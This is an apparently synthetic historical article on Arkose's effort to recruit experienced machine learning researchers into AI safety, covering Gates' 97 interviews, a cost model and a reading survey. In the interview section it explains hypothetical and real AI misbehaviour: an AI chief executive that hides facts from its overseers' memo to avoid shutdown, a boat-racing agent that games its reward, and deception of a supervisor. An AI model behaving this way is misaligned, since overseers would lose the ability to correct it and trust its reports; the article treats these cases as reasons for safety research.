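# Arkose and the effort to bring experienced machine learning researchers into AI safety, 2022–2025

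## Why approach working researchers rather than students

Arkose was a small nonprofit that held one-to-one calls with people already working in machine learning and tried to help them start research on AI safety. Its audience included professors, PhD students, and researchers and engineers in industry, all of whom it called mid-career professionals in *Organizational Updates & Ways to Get Involved* (2024). The organisation grew out of 97 interviews that its founder, Vael Gates, held with AI researchers in 2022, and it closed in June 2025 for lack of funding.

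AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Arkose dealt mostly with technical research on large-scale risks from advanced AI. AI alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Field-building is work that increases the number, skill or standing of the people in a research field, as opposed to doing the research. Examples include teaching a course, finding a mentor for a newcomer, running a workshop and making grants.

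80,000 Hours' career guide *AI safety fieldbuilding* (2026) estimates that the number of people working full time on risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025. Public interest in language models explains some of that growth, but field-building seems to have contributed too. In a survey of a few hundred people who work on AI safety, run by the field's largest funder, Coefficient Giving, more than 60% named a particular field-building project among the main reasons for their choice of career.

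In 2022 the usual routes into AI safety suited people early in their careers. Student groups at universities such as Harvard and Stanford introduced undergraduates to the subject. A newcomer could take an online course, join a summer programme or AI Safety Camp, or apply to MATS, which Stanford students had started part time and which pairs aspiring researchers with established ones. A professor, or someone five years into an industry research job, had far fewer options.

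### Gates' argument

Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, made the case for this older group in July 2022 in *Announcing the AI Safety Field Building Hub*, the post that launched Arkose's predecessor. The goal was to get more very talented people into alignment research, and Gates thought the field was neglecting talent at PhD level and above. But researchers at that stage are less willing than college students to change careers without "a lot of infrastructure" around them. They need funding, jobs to move into, and some assurance that colleagues will respect the work. So the AI research community as a whole also has to change its views, until safety research brings prestige and promotion as other research does.

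A fourth-year PhD student may find the safety arguments convincing, but if their adviser thinks the subject is science fiction and no hiring committee will count papers on it, the sensible choice is to finish the thesis they already have. Persuading such a student therefore does little unless someone also persuades the adviser.

Gates presented all this as intuition, without data. The reluctance that makes norms so important also makes each senior researcher expensive to recruit, while a second-year undergraduate has almost nothing to give up and can still choose courses, supervisors and a first job with safety in mind. Outreach to researchers is therefore the better use of money only if each one who moves is worth much more than a student.

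### The shortage of mentors

In September 2022 Akash, a field-builder, published a list of 11 projects that he wanted to see, including "Targeted Outreach to Experienced Researchers". He argued mainly that promising researchers are easier to identify than promising undergraduates, whose potential has to be guessed. Researchers in computer science, mathematics or philosophy have published work, so an organisation could read the literature and choose whom to approach. Another reason is that experienced people can train others, and a commenter on the list described a shortage of mentors. The commenter had asked a MATS organiser whether a rival programme could open at MIT, and the organiser replied that only one of the two would survive, because only about 15 people were capable of that kind of mentoring.

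Lawrence Chan, who worked on a research team, made the same diagnosis in *What I would do if I wasn't at ARC Evals* (2023). Chan thought the community had done an incredible job with students and other juniors, but that its comparative lack of senior researchers had caused a massive shortage of mentors and team leads. University posts are attractive partly because they give researchers access to students. 80,000 Hours notes that academics who care at all about mentoring can train dozens of people while spending most of their time on research.

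Still, professors who are new to AI safety can't do everything that the 15 mentors could. These professors know how to scope a project and supervise a thesis, but they may not know which safety problems matter. One of the open questions Chan listed was how good mentorship is when it doesn't bear directly on those problems. In a later note on the post, he wrote that in hindsight he would have replaced "onboarding senior academics" on his list with policy work at government AI safety institutes. By then he had organised a workshop at ICML 2024, a leading machine learning conference, on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what neural networks compute internally. The room was so full that some people could not enter because of the fire code, but he was unsure how much value the workshop had produced for AI safety.

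The shortage has lasted. In late 2025 MATS Research, which runs the MATS programme, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They described organisations that had money to hire but too few people who could supervise, and so took only candidates who needed almost no supervision. Automation was making this worse. Senior engineers could spot and correct bad AI-written code that juniors often accepted, and the organisations expected to want fewer junior technical staff within two to five years. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the published evidence, reaches a similar conclusion about research: fellowships will turn out 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, and new programmes would help most if they recruited more senior people or filled the remaining gaps in hiring. The review relies heavily on evidence from MATS, though, so it adds little independent support.

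Others think the shortage is outside research. Chris Clay's *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* (2025) argues that almost all entry programmes aim at researchers even though research is not the most neglected career in the field. *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* (2026) argues that the field is short of senior professionals with judgement built over years in operations, management, communications or policy. If so, Arkose was right to approach experienced people, but its focus on researchers only partly matched the shortage.

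*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* (2026) points out that the standard route into AI safety, a three-month fellowship, requires someone with an established career to quit and take a large pay cut, with no guarantee of a job afterwards. It proposes inviting people based on their track record, teaching them the basics through a week of reading and a weekend workshop, and then funding their move. One reader objected that some of the friction is useful because it selects for committed people. That objection is stronger for someone joining a small organisation whose staff must agree on its purpose than for a professor who keeps their post and redirects a third of their lab.

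### The risk of doing harm

Gates thought that clumsy outreach to researchers could do more damage than clumsy outreach to students, so they planned to be restrictive about hiring. They rated one-to-one conversations the "highest-risk" project on their list and said they would not be surprised to decide quickly that it was a bad idea. Akash urged anyone considering his version to consult experienced safety researchers first, and noted that people disagreed about how to weigh the possible gains against the dangers.

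The worry is that a bad conversation leaves a researcher less interested than before. 80,000 Hours suggests this might happen more with the most capable people, because they have high standards and good alternatives. If Gates is right that senior people matter because their opinions shape what a lab or department takes seriously, then a professor who comes away thinking that AI safety people are amateurs will shape opinion too.

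Nobody in this debate has a figure for how often outreach puts people off. 80,000 Hours says it has seen field-building discourage people, but it thinks people rarely give up on the subject after one bad impression. It also concedes that people who never get involved are hard to survey. This is a serious problem because any survey of participants will miss most of the people outreach discouraged. When Arkose closed, its staff suggested that funders might have held back because of the risk of putting people off, but stressed that this was a guess.

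Chan and Gates disagreed about who should approach senior researchers. Chan advised people without academic credentials and some seniority against trying to recruit senior academics, because junior people are less persuasive. His post recommends putting senior academics in touch with other professors, and publishing early work on a research agenda to show that it is academically viable. Gates wanted to find out whether people below postdoctoral level could do the outreach with enough training. If Chan is right, the outreach needs senior people, who are already scarce and whose numbers it is meant to increase.

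### Putting numbers on the choice

In July 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does both research and field-building, published a cost model that allows a rough comparison. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) defines its unit, the quality-adjusted research year or QARY. One QARY is a year of work (40 hours a week for 50 weeks) by a research scientist of average ability for the machine learning community, who is at peak productivity, stays in the AI profession, and does the work now. The topic must be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make models withstand inputs designed to fool them. Anything that differs from this standard counts for more or less than one. For each participant the Center calculated

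QARYs = role weight × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

with the integral running over the 60 years after the programme starts. It did this once on the assumption that the programme ran and once on the assumption that it did not. The difference is the counterfactual effect, and dividing it by the cost in millions of dollars gives the score.

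The role weights are 1 for a research scientist, 10 for a professor, and 0.1 for an engineer or a PhD student, so an hour of a professor's time counts as much as a hundred hours of a PhD student's. The Center estimated that PhD students' average weight rises to about 0.67 after they graduate, allowing for the chance that some become professors.

Two toy examples illustrate the calculation. In the first, $200,000 supports 10 undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, and the programme moves those who do from irrelevant work to adversarial robustness for 58 years. Each student yields 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, the group yields 11.6, and the score is 58 per $1 million. In the second, $100,000 reaches 100 working researchers and shifts 1% of each one's research for 60 years. Each researcher yields 0.6 QARYs, the group yields 60, and the score is 600. A programme can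 therefore score higher by slightly changing the work of people who are already researchers than by completely changing the work of students who probably won't become researchers.

The Center's estimates for real programmes and representative ones came out as follows. NeurIPS is another of the leading machine learning conferences.

| Programme | Audience | Cost | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1 million |
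|---|---|---|---|---|
| University student group | Undergraduates and PhD students | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | Undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge (prize contest) | Working researchers and engineers | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| NeurIPS safety workshop | Working researchers | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| NeurIPS safety social | Working researchers | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

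On these figures, the workshop scored about 10 times as high as undergraduate stipends, and the social about 85 times as high. The prize contest was also for professionals but scored only slightly higher than the stipends, so seniority alone does not produce a high score. Much of the difference comes from cost, which was roughly $15 per person for the social and $200 for the workshop. The role weights roughly doubled the scores of both conference events, which attracted many professors, and lowered the score of the contest, where engineers were common.

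The value of a person's research also depends on when it begins. The model has a research discount rate, which is how much less a year of research is worth if it begins one year later, and the Center set it at 20%. An undergraduate now in their third year might finish a PhD in about eight years, and a research year beginning then would be worth 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, of a research year today. Someone who believes that research grows 20% more valuable with each year of waiting would instead value that future year at 1.2⁸, or about 4.3, research years today, which is about 26 times as much.

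The Center chose a 20% rate because research topics tend to grow exponentially at first, so a person who joins a field of three has far more influence than one who joins a field of 300. It thought even 30% plausible. Those who prefer a low or negative rate reply that the most useful safety work may need models and concepts that do not exist yet. Much of the advantage of professionals over students depends on which rate is used. Before the Center adjusted for productivity, career changes and delay, the workshop scored 47,000, less than three times the stipends' 18,000. The adjustments cut the stipends' score about 50-fold and the workshop's only 14-fold.

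Short timelines, meaning forecasts that AI will soon match human experts, raise the discount rate. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* (2025) argues that human safety researchers will be largely obsolete once AI can do nearly all remote work, so student groups should favour graduate students and skilled researchers who could contribute within two or three years. It suggests sending interested professors and graduate students to Arkose for a call. A commenter disagreed, arguing that people with little experience in AI safety had often produced some of the best work and that, over two years, undergraduates would often look more promising than graduate students. The eight-year delay assumes that a student does a PhD before contributing, so if a good undergraduate can publish something useful next summer, most of the penalty disappears. Short timelines also weaken the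 case for the other half of Gates' plan, because the norms of a whole discipline seldom change in two years.

None of these scores is very reliable. The Center described most of its assumptions as "first-pass guesses", and the role weights are its own judgements of what people in different jobs are worth. It also ran several of the programmes it compared. To estimate how much participants' research changed, it asked practitioners what they believed and adjusted the answers for consistency, a method it admitted was not robust for such an important number. One reader who worked through the code was surprised that the social's score implied a gain of about half a QARY per attendee from a single event. The Center also warned that the choice between two plausible views of which topics are relevant could change a programme's estimated impact a thousandfold. The ranking would stay the same if every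 programme's estimate changed by the same factor, but it could reverse if the change favoured the topics students take up over those professionals take up.

The Center's model also left a gap for Arkose because none of its programmes was a one-to-one call. The social's $15 a head does not carry over, since each call takes an adviser's time for a single researcher, whom somebody must first find and persuade to book. A conversation about a researcher's own work might also have more effect than an evening in a conference hall, but the model does not estimate this.

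## The 97 interviews with AI researchers, February–March 2022

Gates had tried one-to-one conversations on a large scale before proposing an organisation based on them. In February and March 2022 they interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of the field and the risks from advanced AI. Each interview took 40 to 60 minutes over Zoom, and Gates paid the interviewees. Ninety-two of them had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. The other five came through recommendations and were generally more senior.

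Gates worked from a list of questions but argued back when they disagreed with an answer, so the interviews were partly a survey and partly an attempt to change minds. Gates' *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022), which released the first 11 conversations, explains that people with established careers have more settled views, and that changing their minds takes more dialogue than with younger people. Gates thought it helped that they came across as friendly, knew the arguments and had a post at Stanford. 83 interviewees agreed to share anonymised transcripts, which appeared with the Hub's support on the "AI Risk Discussions" website (2023).

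### Who agreed to talk

The invitation's opening lines, which Gates gave in a comment on the transcripts, described a study of how "productive and active AI researchers" see AI and its future. The invitation did not mention AI safety. It included two sample questions, one about AI's largest benefits and risks and one about how the recipient would like to change colleagues' views.

Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% of the conference authors replied. Gates thought this had tilted the sample towards friendly, sociable people who had time and wanted to help, to talk about their work or to earn the money. The project's *Interviews* page calls the 92 conference authors "randomly selected", which can only be true of the people Gates emailed. Leaving safety out of the invitation kept the sample from filling up with people who were already worried about it, but could not prevent a tilt towards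 agreeable people, who may be quicker to tell an interviewer that an argument is sound.

The interviewees were young, with a median age of about 30, estimated from when they finished their first degree. Thirty-eight were PhD students and only 15 were professors, including ten assistant professors and three full professors. Eighty-seven were men, and 57 worked in the United States. The median h-index was 8, meaning eight papers with at least eight citations each. The interviews therefore provide little evidence about the senior academics whose opinions shape a department, but they cover the wider group that Arkose later served.

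### The two arguments

Gates began with open questions about AI's benefits, its risks and the world in 50 years. They then asked when, if ever, AI would be general enough to do all current human jobs, including those of a scientist or a chief executive. Gates loosely called such systems artificial general intelligence (AGI). The interview centered on two arguments about them.

In discussing the alignment problem, Gates asked for reactions to the claim that "highly intelligent systems will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended", and that this is dangerous. Their example was an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Someone has to turn those instructions into a mathematical objective that a machine can optimise, and nobody knows how to do this well for human values.

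In a Stanford talk that June, Gates (2022) described a real case from a boat-racing video game. The designers wanted an AI to win races but rewarded it for points. It found a corner of the course where bonus items kept reappearing, and it circled there collecting them without finishing the race.

The other, the instrumental incentives argument, holds that highly capable systems will have reason to make sure "that they are not shut off" or held back, whatever their goals, and that this is dangerous. Gates returned to the example of the AI chief executive. Humans must approve its plans on the basis of a one-page memo, and the AI notices that they shut it down when the memo includes certain facts. It can't make a profit while it is off, so it leaves those facts out. The AI protects itself because staying on helps it reach its goal, not because anyone gave it a survival instinct, and staying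 on would help with almost any other goal too. Gates cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who adds that acquiring resources and self-improvement also help with nearly every goal.

The two arguments are more worrying together. Engineers normally deal with a badly specified objective by switching the system off, fixing it and trying again. If the system can prevent that, they may have only one chance to get the objective right. This reasoning applies only to a system that can plan ahead and predict how its overseers will react. Gates acknowledged in 2022 that existing systems were not good enough at this for such incentives to arise.

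### What the researchers answered

In *Analyze transcripts*, Shermohammed and Gates (2023) found that 73 of the 97 researchers said at some point that AGI would come. Of those, 32% expected it within 50 years, 40% in 50 to 200 years and 18% later than that, while 28% gave a very wide range. Some gave more than one answer. Thirty people said at some point that AGI would never come, usually because they couldn't see it following from current progress. Nine of the 30 also gave a date range. The analysts checked four of these nine cases, and in each the person said "never" first, so these four seem to have revised their view as they talked.

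Opinion on the two arguments was split.

| Argument | Said "valid" at some point | Never said "valid" | No answer | Said "invalid" at some point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | 55 | 40 | 2 | 58 |
| Instrumental incentives | 55 | 36 | 6 | 51 |

The analysts counted anyone who ever said "valid" as agreeing, even if the same person also said "invalid". At least 18 people said both about the alignment problem, and at least 15 about instrumental incentives. Counting anyone who ever said "invalid" as disagreeing would leave at most 37 in agreement on the alignment problem and at most 40 on instrumental incentives. The labels are also rough, because one person assigned most of them without blinding, and Gates corrected some but did not check them all.

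People who rejected the alignment argument often said that developers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work, or that testing would catch failures before release. Some said that perfect alignment isn't necessary, since humans aren't perfectly aligned with each other. Gates replied that most humans have much less power than such an AI might have, and that their values differ less because they share a biology and much of a culture.

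The most common objections to the argument about instrumental incentives were that nobody would design the objective that way and that humans or other AI systems would supervise the system. The design objection is weaker than it looks because the argument applies to nearly every objective, not just foolish ones. Supervision is a better answer because it doesn't depend on choosing the right goal, but Gates pointed out that a system that reasons better than its supervisor might deceive the supervisor.

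Gates had more sympathy for researchers who said that nobody can predict how future systems will fail until those systems are closer. That objection depends on timelines, since waiting makes sense if AGI is 300 years and several scientific revolutions away. Another 17 people thought misuse of AI by humans was the bigger problem, and 11 thought other large-scale risks were more dangerous than AGI. Russia invaded Ukraine during the interview period, and several people brought up nuclear war.

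Most interviewees (76%) had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Thirty of those who called the alignment argument valid had never heard the term before.

A computational neuroscientist who appears under a code name in *Interview with cvgig* (2022) accepted much of the case without wanting to act on it. They said "I completely agree" to the alignment argument. They said the danger from instrumental incentives depended on the objective, and thought it ridiculous to have a company's AI maximise profit when it could maximise happiness. But they also said that simple objectives go wrong in complex systems anyway. They had not heard of AI alignment. To work on it, they would need strong evidence that the field was heading towards an existential risk in the next few years, or that their own research was contributing to one. They enjoyed the interview but said it had not changed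 their mind.

David Duvenaud, a machine learning researcher at the University of Toronto, was already a self-described "hanger-on to the AI safety world". In *Interview with David Duvenaud* (2022), he guessed that expensive AI systems would do some professional work, such as a lawyer's, reasonably well in five to ten years. He expected very rapid change five or ten years after that, though he said it could all take a decade or two longer. His own research was on something else, which he described as a fun niche with problems within his reach that did not need engineering on the scale of DeepMind's or OpenAI's.

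Fifty-five people gave some answer about whether they would do alignment research themselves. Three already did, and 13 were interested but had reservations. Almost all of the 13 said they would need to learn more, or to have a specific research question or some incentive. Those who said no mostly had other priorities and skills, or wanted to see examples of the problem in current systems.

Gates tended to skip this question with people who had rejected the arguments or thought AGI would never come, because it would have frustrated them. So 13 in 55, or 24%, is probably too high for the whole group. If nobody else would have been interested, the share would be 13%.

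Among interviewees with answers to both questions, 32% of those who called the alignment argument valid were interested in alignment research or already doing it, almost the same as the 31% among the rest. This comparison is less reliable because Gates questioned people selectively, and the sceptics they did ask may have been unusually open. Still, the result fits Gates' view that persuasion alone is not enough. Gates concluded that recruiters should offer researchers concrete problems close to their current work, so that they can add a project without abandoning a whole line of research.

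### The follow-up

On 29 July 2022, about five months later, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees. The other 11 had agreed to publication before their interviews, so Gates did not contact them again. In the email, Gates first asked for permission to publish the transcript, then asked whether the interview had had a lasting effect on the person's beliefs and whether it had caused them to take any new actions in their work. Eighty-two people replied. Forty-two of them (51%) reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) reported a new action. Only four people did not reply, so missing replies can't explain the results.

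The belief question did not measure the direction or size of any change in views. Of those who had called the alignment argument valid, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of everyone else. The analysts thought this suggested that unconvinced people had still found the discussion interesting. Some of the 42 may therefore have left with new thoughts but no more concern than before. They were also answering their interviewer, who had plainly hoped to have an effect.

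There was no comparison group either. Several impressive AI models came out in April and May 2022, including the image generator DALL-E 2, so researchers' views of AI may have been changing anyway. Asking similar researchers who had not been interviewed whether their beliefs or work had changed since February would have given some idea of the size of that change.

None of the 12 people who reported a new action had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview. Seven had said no and five had no recorded answer. Almost none of the 12 had heard of AI alignment before. This is weak evidence that stated interest doesn't predict action, because only 11 of the 13 interested people answered the follow-up. At the overall rate of 15%, fewer than two of them would have reported an action, which is close to the zero who did. It is also unclear what counted as an action. Gates suggested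 that it might include getting a colleague involved.

Marius Hobbhahn, then a PhD student in Tübingen, drew on 100 to 200 conversations for *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022). Most were with PhD students, and some were brief chats at a poster. People were more open than he had expected, but he also found that even those who agreed that the problem was serious "rarely change their actions". Many preferred to describe their existing topic so that it sounded more like AI safety. Like Gates, he found it most useful to suggest options near a person's current research, such as reward design for someone in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

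### Who was receptive

Gates spent more than 40 hours looking for traits that would predict how a conversation would go. *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (2023) reported that researchers at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments. The rank correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.37 across 67 people; it is negative because the best university has rank 1. Those who accepted both arguments also had a higher average h-index, but age made little difference.

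People in reinforcement learning and statistical inference seemed more sympathetic, and people in computer vision and optimisation less interested, so Gates planned to contact more people from the first two subfields and fewer from the others. Gates called the subfield data chaotic, however, and warned readers not to trust it.

The university result needs a similar warning. It comes from a table that compares 12 answers with 31 facts about the interviewees, or 372 pairs. If none of the pairs were related, about 18 or 19 would still be statistically significant (p < 0.05) by chance. In one version of the table, 17 were. University rank had a p-value of 0.002, which is unremarkable for one of the lowest p-values out of 372. Shermohammed and Gates said that it would not be fair to call these correlations significant.

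A better-supported finding is that interviewees who said they had changed their minds were much more likely to report a lasting effect on their beliefs months later (a correlation of 0.49 across 50 people, p = 0.0004). Gates had asked near the end of some interviews whether the person had changed their mind about anything, and 24 of the 58 with an answer said yes. The correlation with new actions was much weaker, at 0.15. Gates suggested using the question to test whether a conversation had worked, but both measures rely on what interviewees told Gates, and some may have said yes both times to be polite. Gates also avoided the question with people who seemed frustrated or very unlikely to have changed their minds, so the 41% who said yes is too high for the whole group.

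In contrast to Gates' interviews, other evidence suggests that senior researchers are less receptive to AI safety. Hobbhahn found postdocs and professors the most dismissive, though he had met only a handful of professors. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field-building insights* used a larger 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group that polls machine learning researchers, and found more sympathy for alignment research among those with five years' experience or less. Gates' sample could have missed this pattern because professors who dismiss such questions are unlikely to give a stranger an hour. The interviewer's status may also matter. Hobbhahn suspected that professors dismissed him partly because he had less experience, which would support Chan's advice to let peers approach senior academics.

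### Views since ChatGPT

The 97 interviews took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so they record what researchers thought when few of them had seen a capable chatbot. The timelines in particular are out of date. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of authors at leading AI conferences in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Gates did not ask for probabilities, so the two sets of answers can't be used to measure how much opinion changed.

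Severin Field's 2025 paper, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, offers a closer comparison. Field used a language model to extract objections from 42 of Gates' interviews and turned the main ones into survey statements. He emailed about 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and got 111 responses. Of these, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought such risks were generally overstated, and 35% thought people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly.

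Familiarity with alignment seems to have grown. Only 33% of Field's respondents had never heard of the alignment problem or knew only the name, whereas 59% of Gates' interviewees did not know the term at all. Self-selection might explain the difference, because Field's consent form told people that the survey was about AI safety. The few safety researchers among Field's respondents don't explain it, because the figure for academics alone was 30%. The instrumental incentives argument remained obscure. The usual technical name for the idea is instrumental convergence, and 63% of Field's respondents knew at most that name.

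Respondents who knew the safety concepts better were somewhat less likely to think the risks overstated, and Field suggested that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. Concern could equally lead to familiarity, since people who are worried about AI have more reason to read about it. In a small related experiment, Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short passages, three warnings about technology and an ordinary news article for comparison, and measured opinions before and after. The passages produced no clear change.

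Field's result looks very different from the 51% of Gates' interviewees who reported a lasting effect. An hour of discussion that answers a person's own objections could well achieve more than five minutes of reading. But Field compared each person's answers before and after, while Gates asked people months later whether they thought they had been affected, and people can report an effect that a direct comparison would not find. Field's experiment could also have missed a modest effect, because it compared four passages and only 87 people were left by the end. Nobody has yet tested conversations like Gates' the way Field tested the passages.

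## The AI Safety Field Building Hub, July 2022 to February 2023

Gates launched the AI Safety Field Building Hub on 28 July 2022, the day before emailing the interviewees to ask what had changed. Newcomers to safety research already had programmes to apply to, but people who wanted to do field-building had to invent a project, find collaborators and build a track record before anyone would fund them. In *Announcing the AI Safety Field Building Hub*, Gates offered them projects, mentoring and funding.

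Gates hired contractors to work remotely for about $30 to $40 an hour, usually for two months before a review. Some would take over a project completely, and Gates would help them find their own funding. Others would stay on part time under Gates. Organisations with field-building ideas but no staff to carry them out could send those ideas to the Hub.

The first project on Gates' list was to train other people to hold one-to-one conversations like the 97 interviews, and then perhaps to pair safety researchers with other AI researchers for individual talks. Commenting as VG on Akash's list of projects, Gates invited people to apply for this work but warned that most would not be a good fit, because experienced researchers have status hierarchies that are hard to see from outside. The Hub's other projects included finishing the analysis of the interviews, sending safety arguments to AI researchers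 for criticism, helping the Center for AI Safety with conference workshops and Chinese translations, and supporting a film about AI safety.

### Funding and the collapse of FTX

Most of the plan depended on funding from the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Stanford University, two anonymous donors and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on risks to humanity's future, also contributed. The Long-Term Future Fund's payout report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists a $9,900 grant to Gates for a study of AI researchers' perceptions of safety. The fund approved it in February 2022, as the interviews were starting and before the Hub existed.

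FTX collapsed in November 2022. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November and wrote in an open letter that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grant commitments (Fortune, 2022). Gates was still encouraging applications on 31 October, but on 12 November they stopped hiring and said they would concentrate on existing projects.

The Hub operated until the start of February 2023, when it had spent nearly all its FTX money. By then, grants from other funders were harder to get. The Long-Term Future Fund had raised its standard for grants at the end of 2022 because less money was available for such work overall, and Bergal and colleagues estimated that the new standard would have ruled out 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. Gates wrote that they were also confused about clawbacks, which are attempts to recover money a bankrupt company has already paid out.

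### What the Hub produced

Gates listed the results in *Retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub* (2023). Much of the work was on the interviews. The Hub anonymised and released 72 more transcripts, bringing the total to 83, and completed the quantitative report and the separate analysis of which researchers were receptive. It also paid for shorter pieces of writing, including a list of alignment organisations and Ash Jafari's analysis of AI safety surveys. About 15 people helped with data, editing and operations.

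The "AI Risk Discussions" website collected the interview material for technical readers. Its main new feature was an interactive guide by Lukas Trötzmüller, who had earlier interviewed 22 people sceptical of the case for AI safety. Each of the main chapters opens with an argument, such as one about instrumental incentives, and readers mark whether they agree. Those who disagree can choose from a list of objections, most of them from Gates' interviews, and read a reply.

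Gates and Trötzmüller liked the guide's interactive format but weren't sure it was a good way to reach researchers. Readers choose from a few options and then get a lot of text arguing against their choice, whereas in a conversation they could explain exactly what they object to. Gates and Trötzmüller wondered whether this would make some readers more resistant, and whether the harm might outweigh the benefit.

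### The reading survey

The Hub's main new research was a pilot survey that Gates ran with Collin Burns, a machine learning researcher. They invited randomly selected researchers who had published at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR in 2021 to spend five paid hours reading about AI safety and answering questions, and 28 people finished. Gates and Burns published the part of the results that compared the readings in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022).

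Everyone got the same eight rated pieces in the same order. People could watch the recorded talks or read transcripts. They rated each piece from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Gates and Burns combined the three ratings into one ranking.

| Overall rank | Author and piece | Purpose in the survey | Part of the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt, "More Is Different for AI" (opening posts) | Ways of thinking about future AI | 2 |
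| 2 | Vael Gates, "Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI" (talk) | What machine learning researchers think | 6 |
| 3 | Sam Bowman, "Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns" | Short overview | 1 |
| 4 | John Schulman, "Frequent arguments about alignment" | Common misconceptions | 7 |
| 5 | Stuart Russell, "Of Myths and Moonshine" | Short overview | 1 |
| 6 | Paul Christiano, "Current work in AI Alignment" (talk) | Research directions | 5 |
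| 7 | Ajeya Cotra, "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning" | How models could become misaligned | 4 |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith, "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI" (talk) | Detailed argument for serious risk | 3 |

Steinhardt ranked first on all three questions. The survey's summary grouped Gates with Bowman, and Schulman with Russell, because their results were close. Carlsmith ranked last on liking and informativeness, and shared the bottom group with Cotra on agreement.

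In their written answers, participants often said they wanted to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear or on existential risk, the risk of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Some asked for material that was "realistic" and not "speculative".

Gates and Burns thought highly of the Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith pieces, which were also popular in effective altruism, the charitable movement from which much of the AI safety community came. They concluded that what this community likes may not work on machine learning researchers. They wanted more short technical introductions, more published papers to share, and more lists of problems researchers could start on immediately. Interested researchers had asked for such problems in the interviews.

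### How far to trust the ranking

The ranking near the top is unreliable. Steinhardt's average score for liking was 5.7 and Gates' was 5.4, each with a standard error of 0.2. One reader calculated that a gap at least this large would appear about 29% of the time if the true averages were equal. With errors of that size, two pieces would have to differ by nearly 0.6 points to pass the usual test of significance. The reader's method treats the two sets of scores as coming from different people, but the same people rated both pieces, so a comparison within each person would be better. Gates had considered a fuller analysis but couldn't work out how to handle three ratings per reading, so they published summary figures and the raw data.

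Everyone went through the pieces in the same order, so nobody can separate the effect of a piece from the effect of its position. Carlsmith's talk came straight after Steinhardt's posts and might have done better without that comparison. Tiredness alone doesn't explain the ranking, since Gates' talk and Schulman's essay came last in the order and both ranked in the top half.

Participants also knew who had written each piece. A reader suggested repeating the study with the names swapped, because people may call an argument speculative when it comes from someone whose standing they don't recognise. Gates agreed that status mattered but doubted they would have the time, money or access to researchers to test it.

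The ratings of Gates' own talk may also be biased, because Gates' name appeared throughout the survey and Gates had not yet paid the participants when they gave their ratings. Gates thought this made little difference, because participants were willing to criticise other pieces and their comments on the talk were mostly about its content. This is somewhat reassuring, but people may criticise a stranger's essay more freely than a talk by the person running the survey.

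### Liking and persuasion

Several readers pointed out that researchers might prefer a piece because they have to accept less to agree with it. Steinhardt writes little about alignment in his posts and makes no explicit claim about existential risk, while Carlsmith and Cotra argue directly that the danger is real. A researcher could enjoy Steinhardt's posts and agree with them fully without changing their own work. If so, choosing material by its ratings would attract people to topics that have little to do with the most serious risks.

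Gates' talk is the main exception, because it came second despite being about alignment and existential risk throughout. One reader suggested that it seemed less speculative because it reported the opinions of the audience's colleagues and answered their objections. If so, researchers will listen to the whole argument if it starts from what people in their field think. But this is only one talk, and its ratings are the easiest to doubt.

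Some readers defended a gentler approach, arguing that an uncontroversial introduction can get researchers thinking about the subject, so they are more open to the stronger arguments months later or arrive at them on their own. Another reader found this alarming because choosing arguments by how well they persuade works equally well for false conclusions. Gates replied that the disagreement depended partly on whether researchers need to think about existential risk at all to make useful progress on alignment, and that nobody had data on what researchers think after reading different material.

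The survey would have been more useful if Gates and Burns had asked how much each piece changed people's minds. One of the passages that produced no clear change in Field's experiment came from the same Russell essay, so a respectable rating in the survey is poor evidence that a piece persuades.

One reader objected that the survey assumed the safety arguments were correct and tested only how to present them. The reader thought many participants already knew the basic arguments and had rejected them, and found it suspicious that the effective altruism community gave so little credit to experts who disagreed. The reader said it would be better to find out why those experts disagreed. Gates pointed to the part of their talk that covered researchers' reasons and said more of the interview data would follow.

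That answers the complaint that nobody had asked, since the interviews had recorded objections at length, but it doesn't settle whether the objections are right. Another reply in the discussion was that disagreement isn't suspicious, because someone with selfish goals could rationally keep working on AI even if the risk were high. This might explain why people who accept the arguments don't act on them, but not why many of Gates' interviewees called the arguments invalid.

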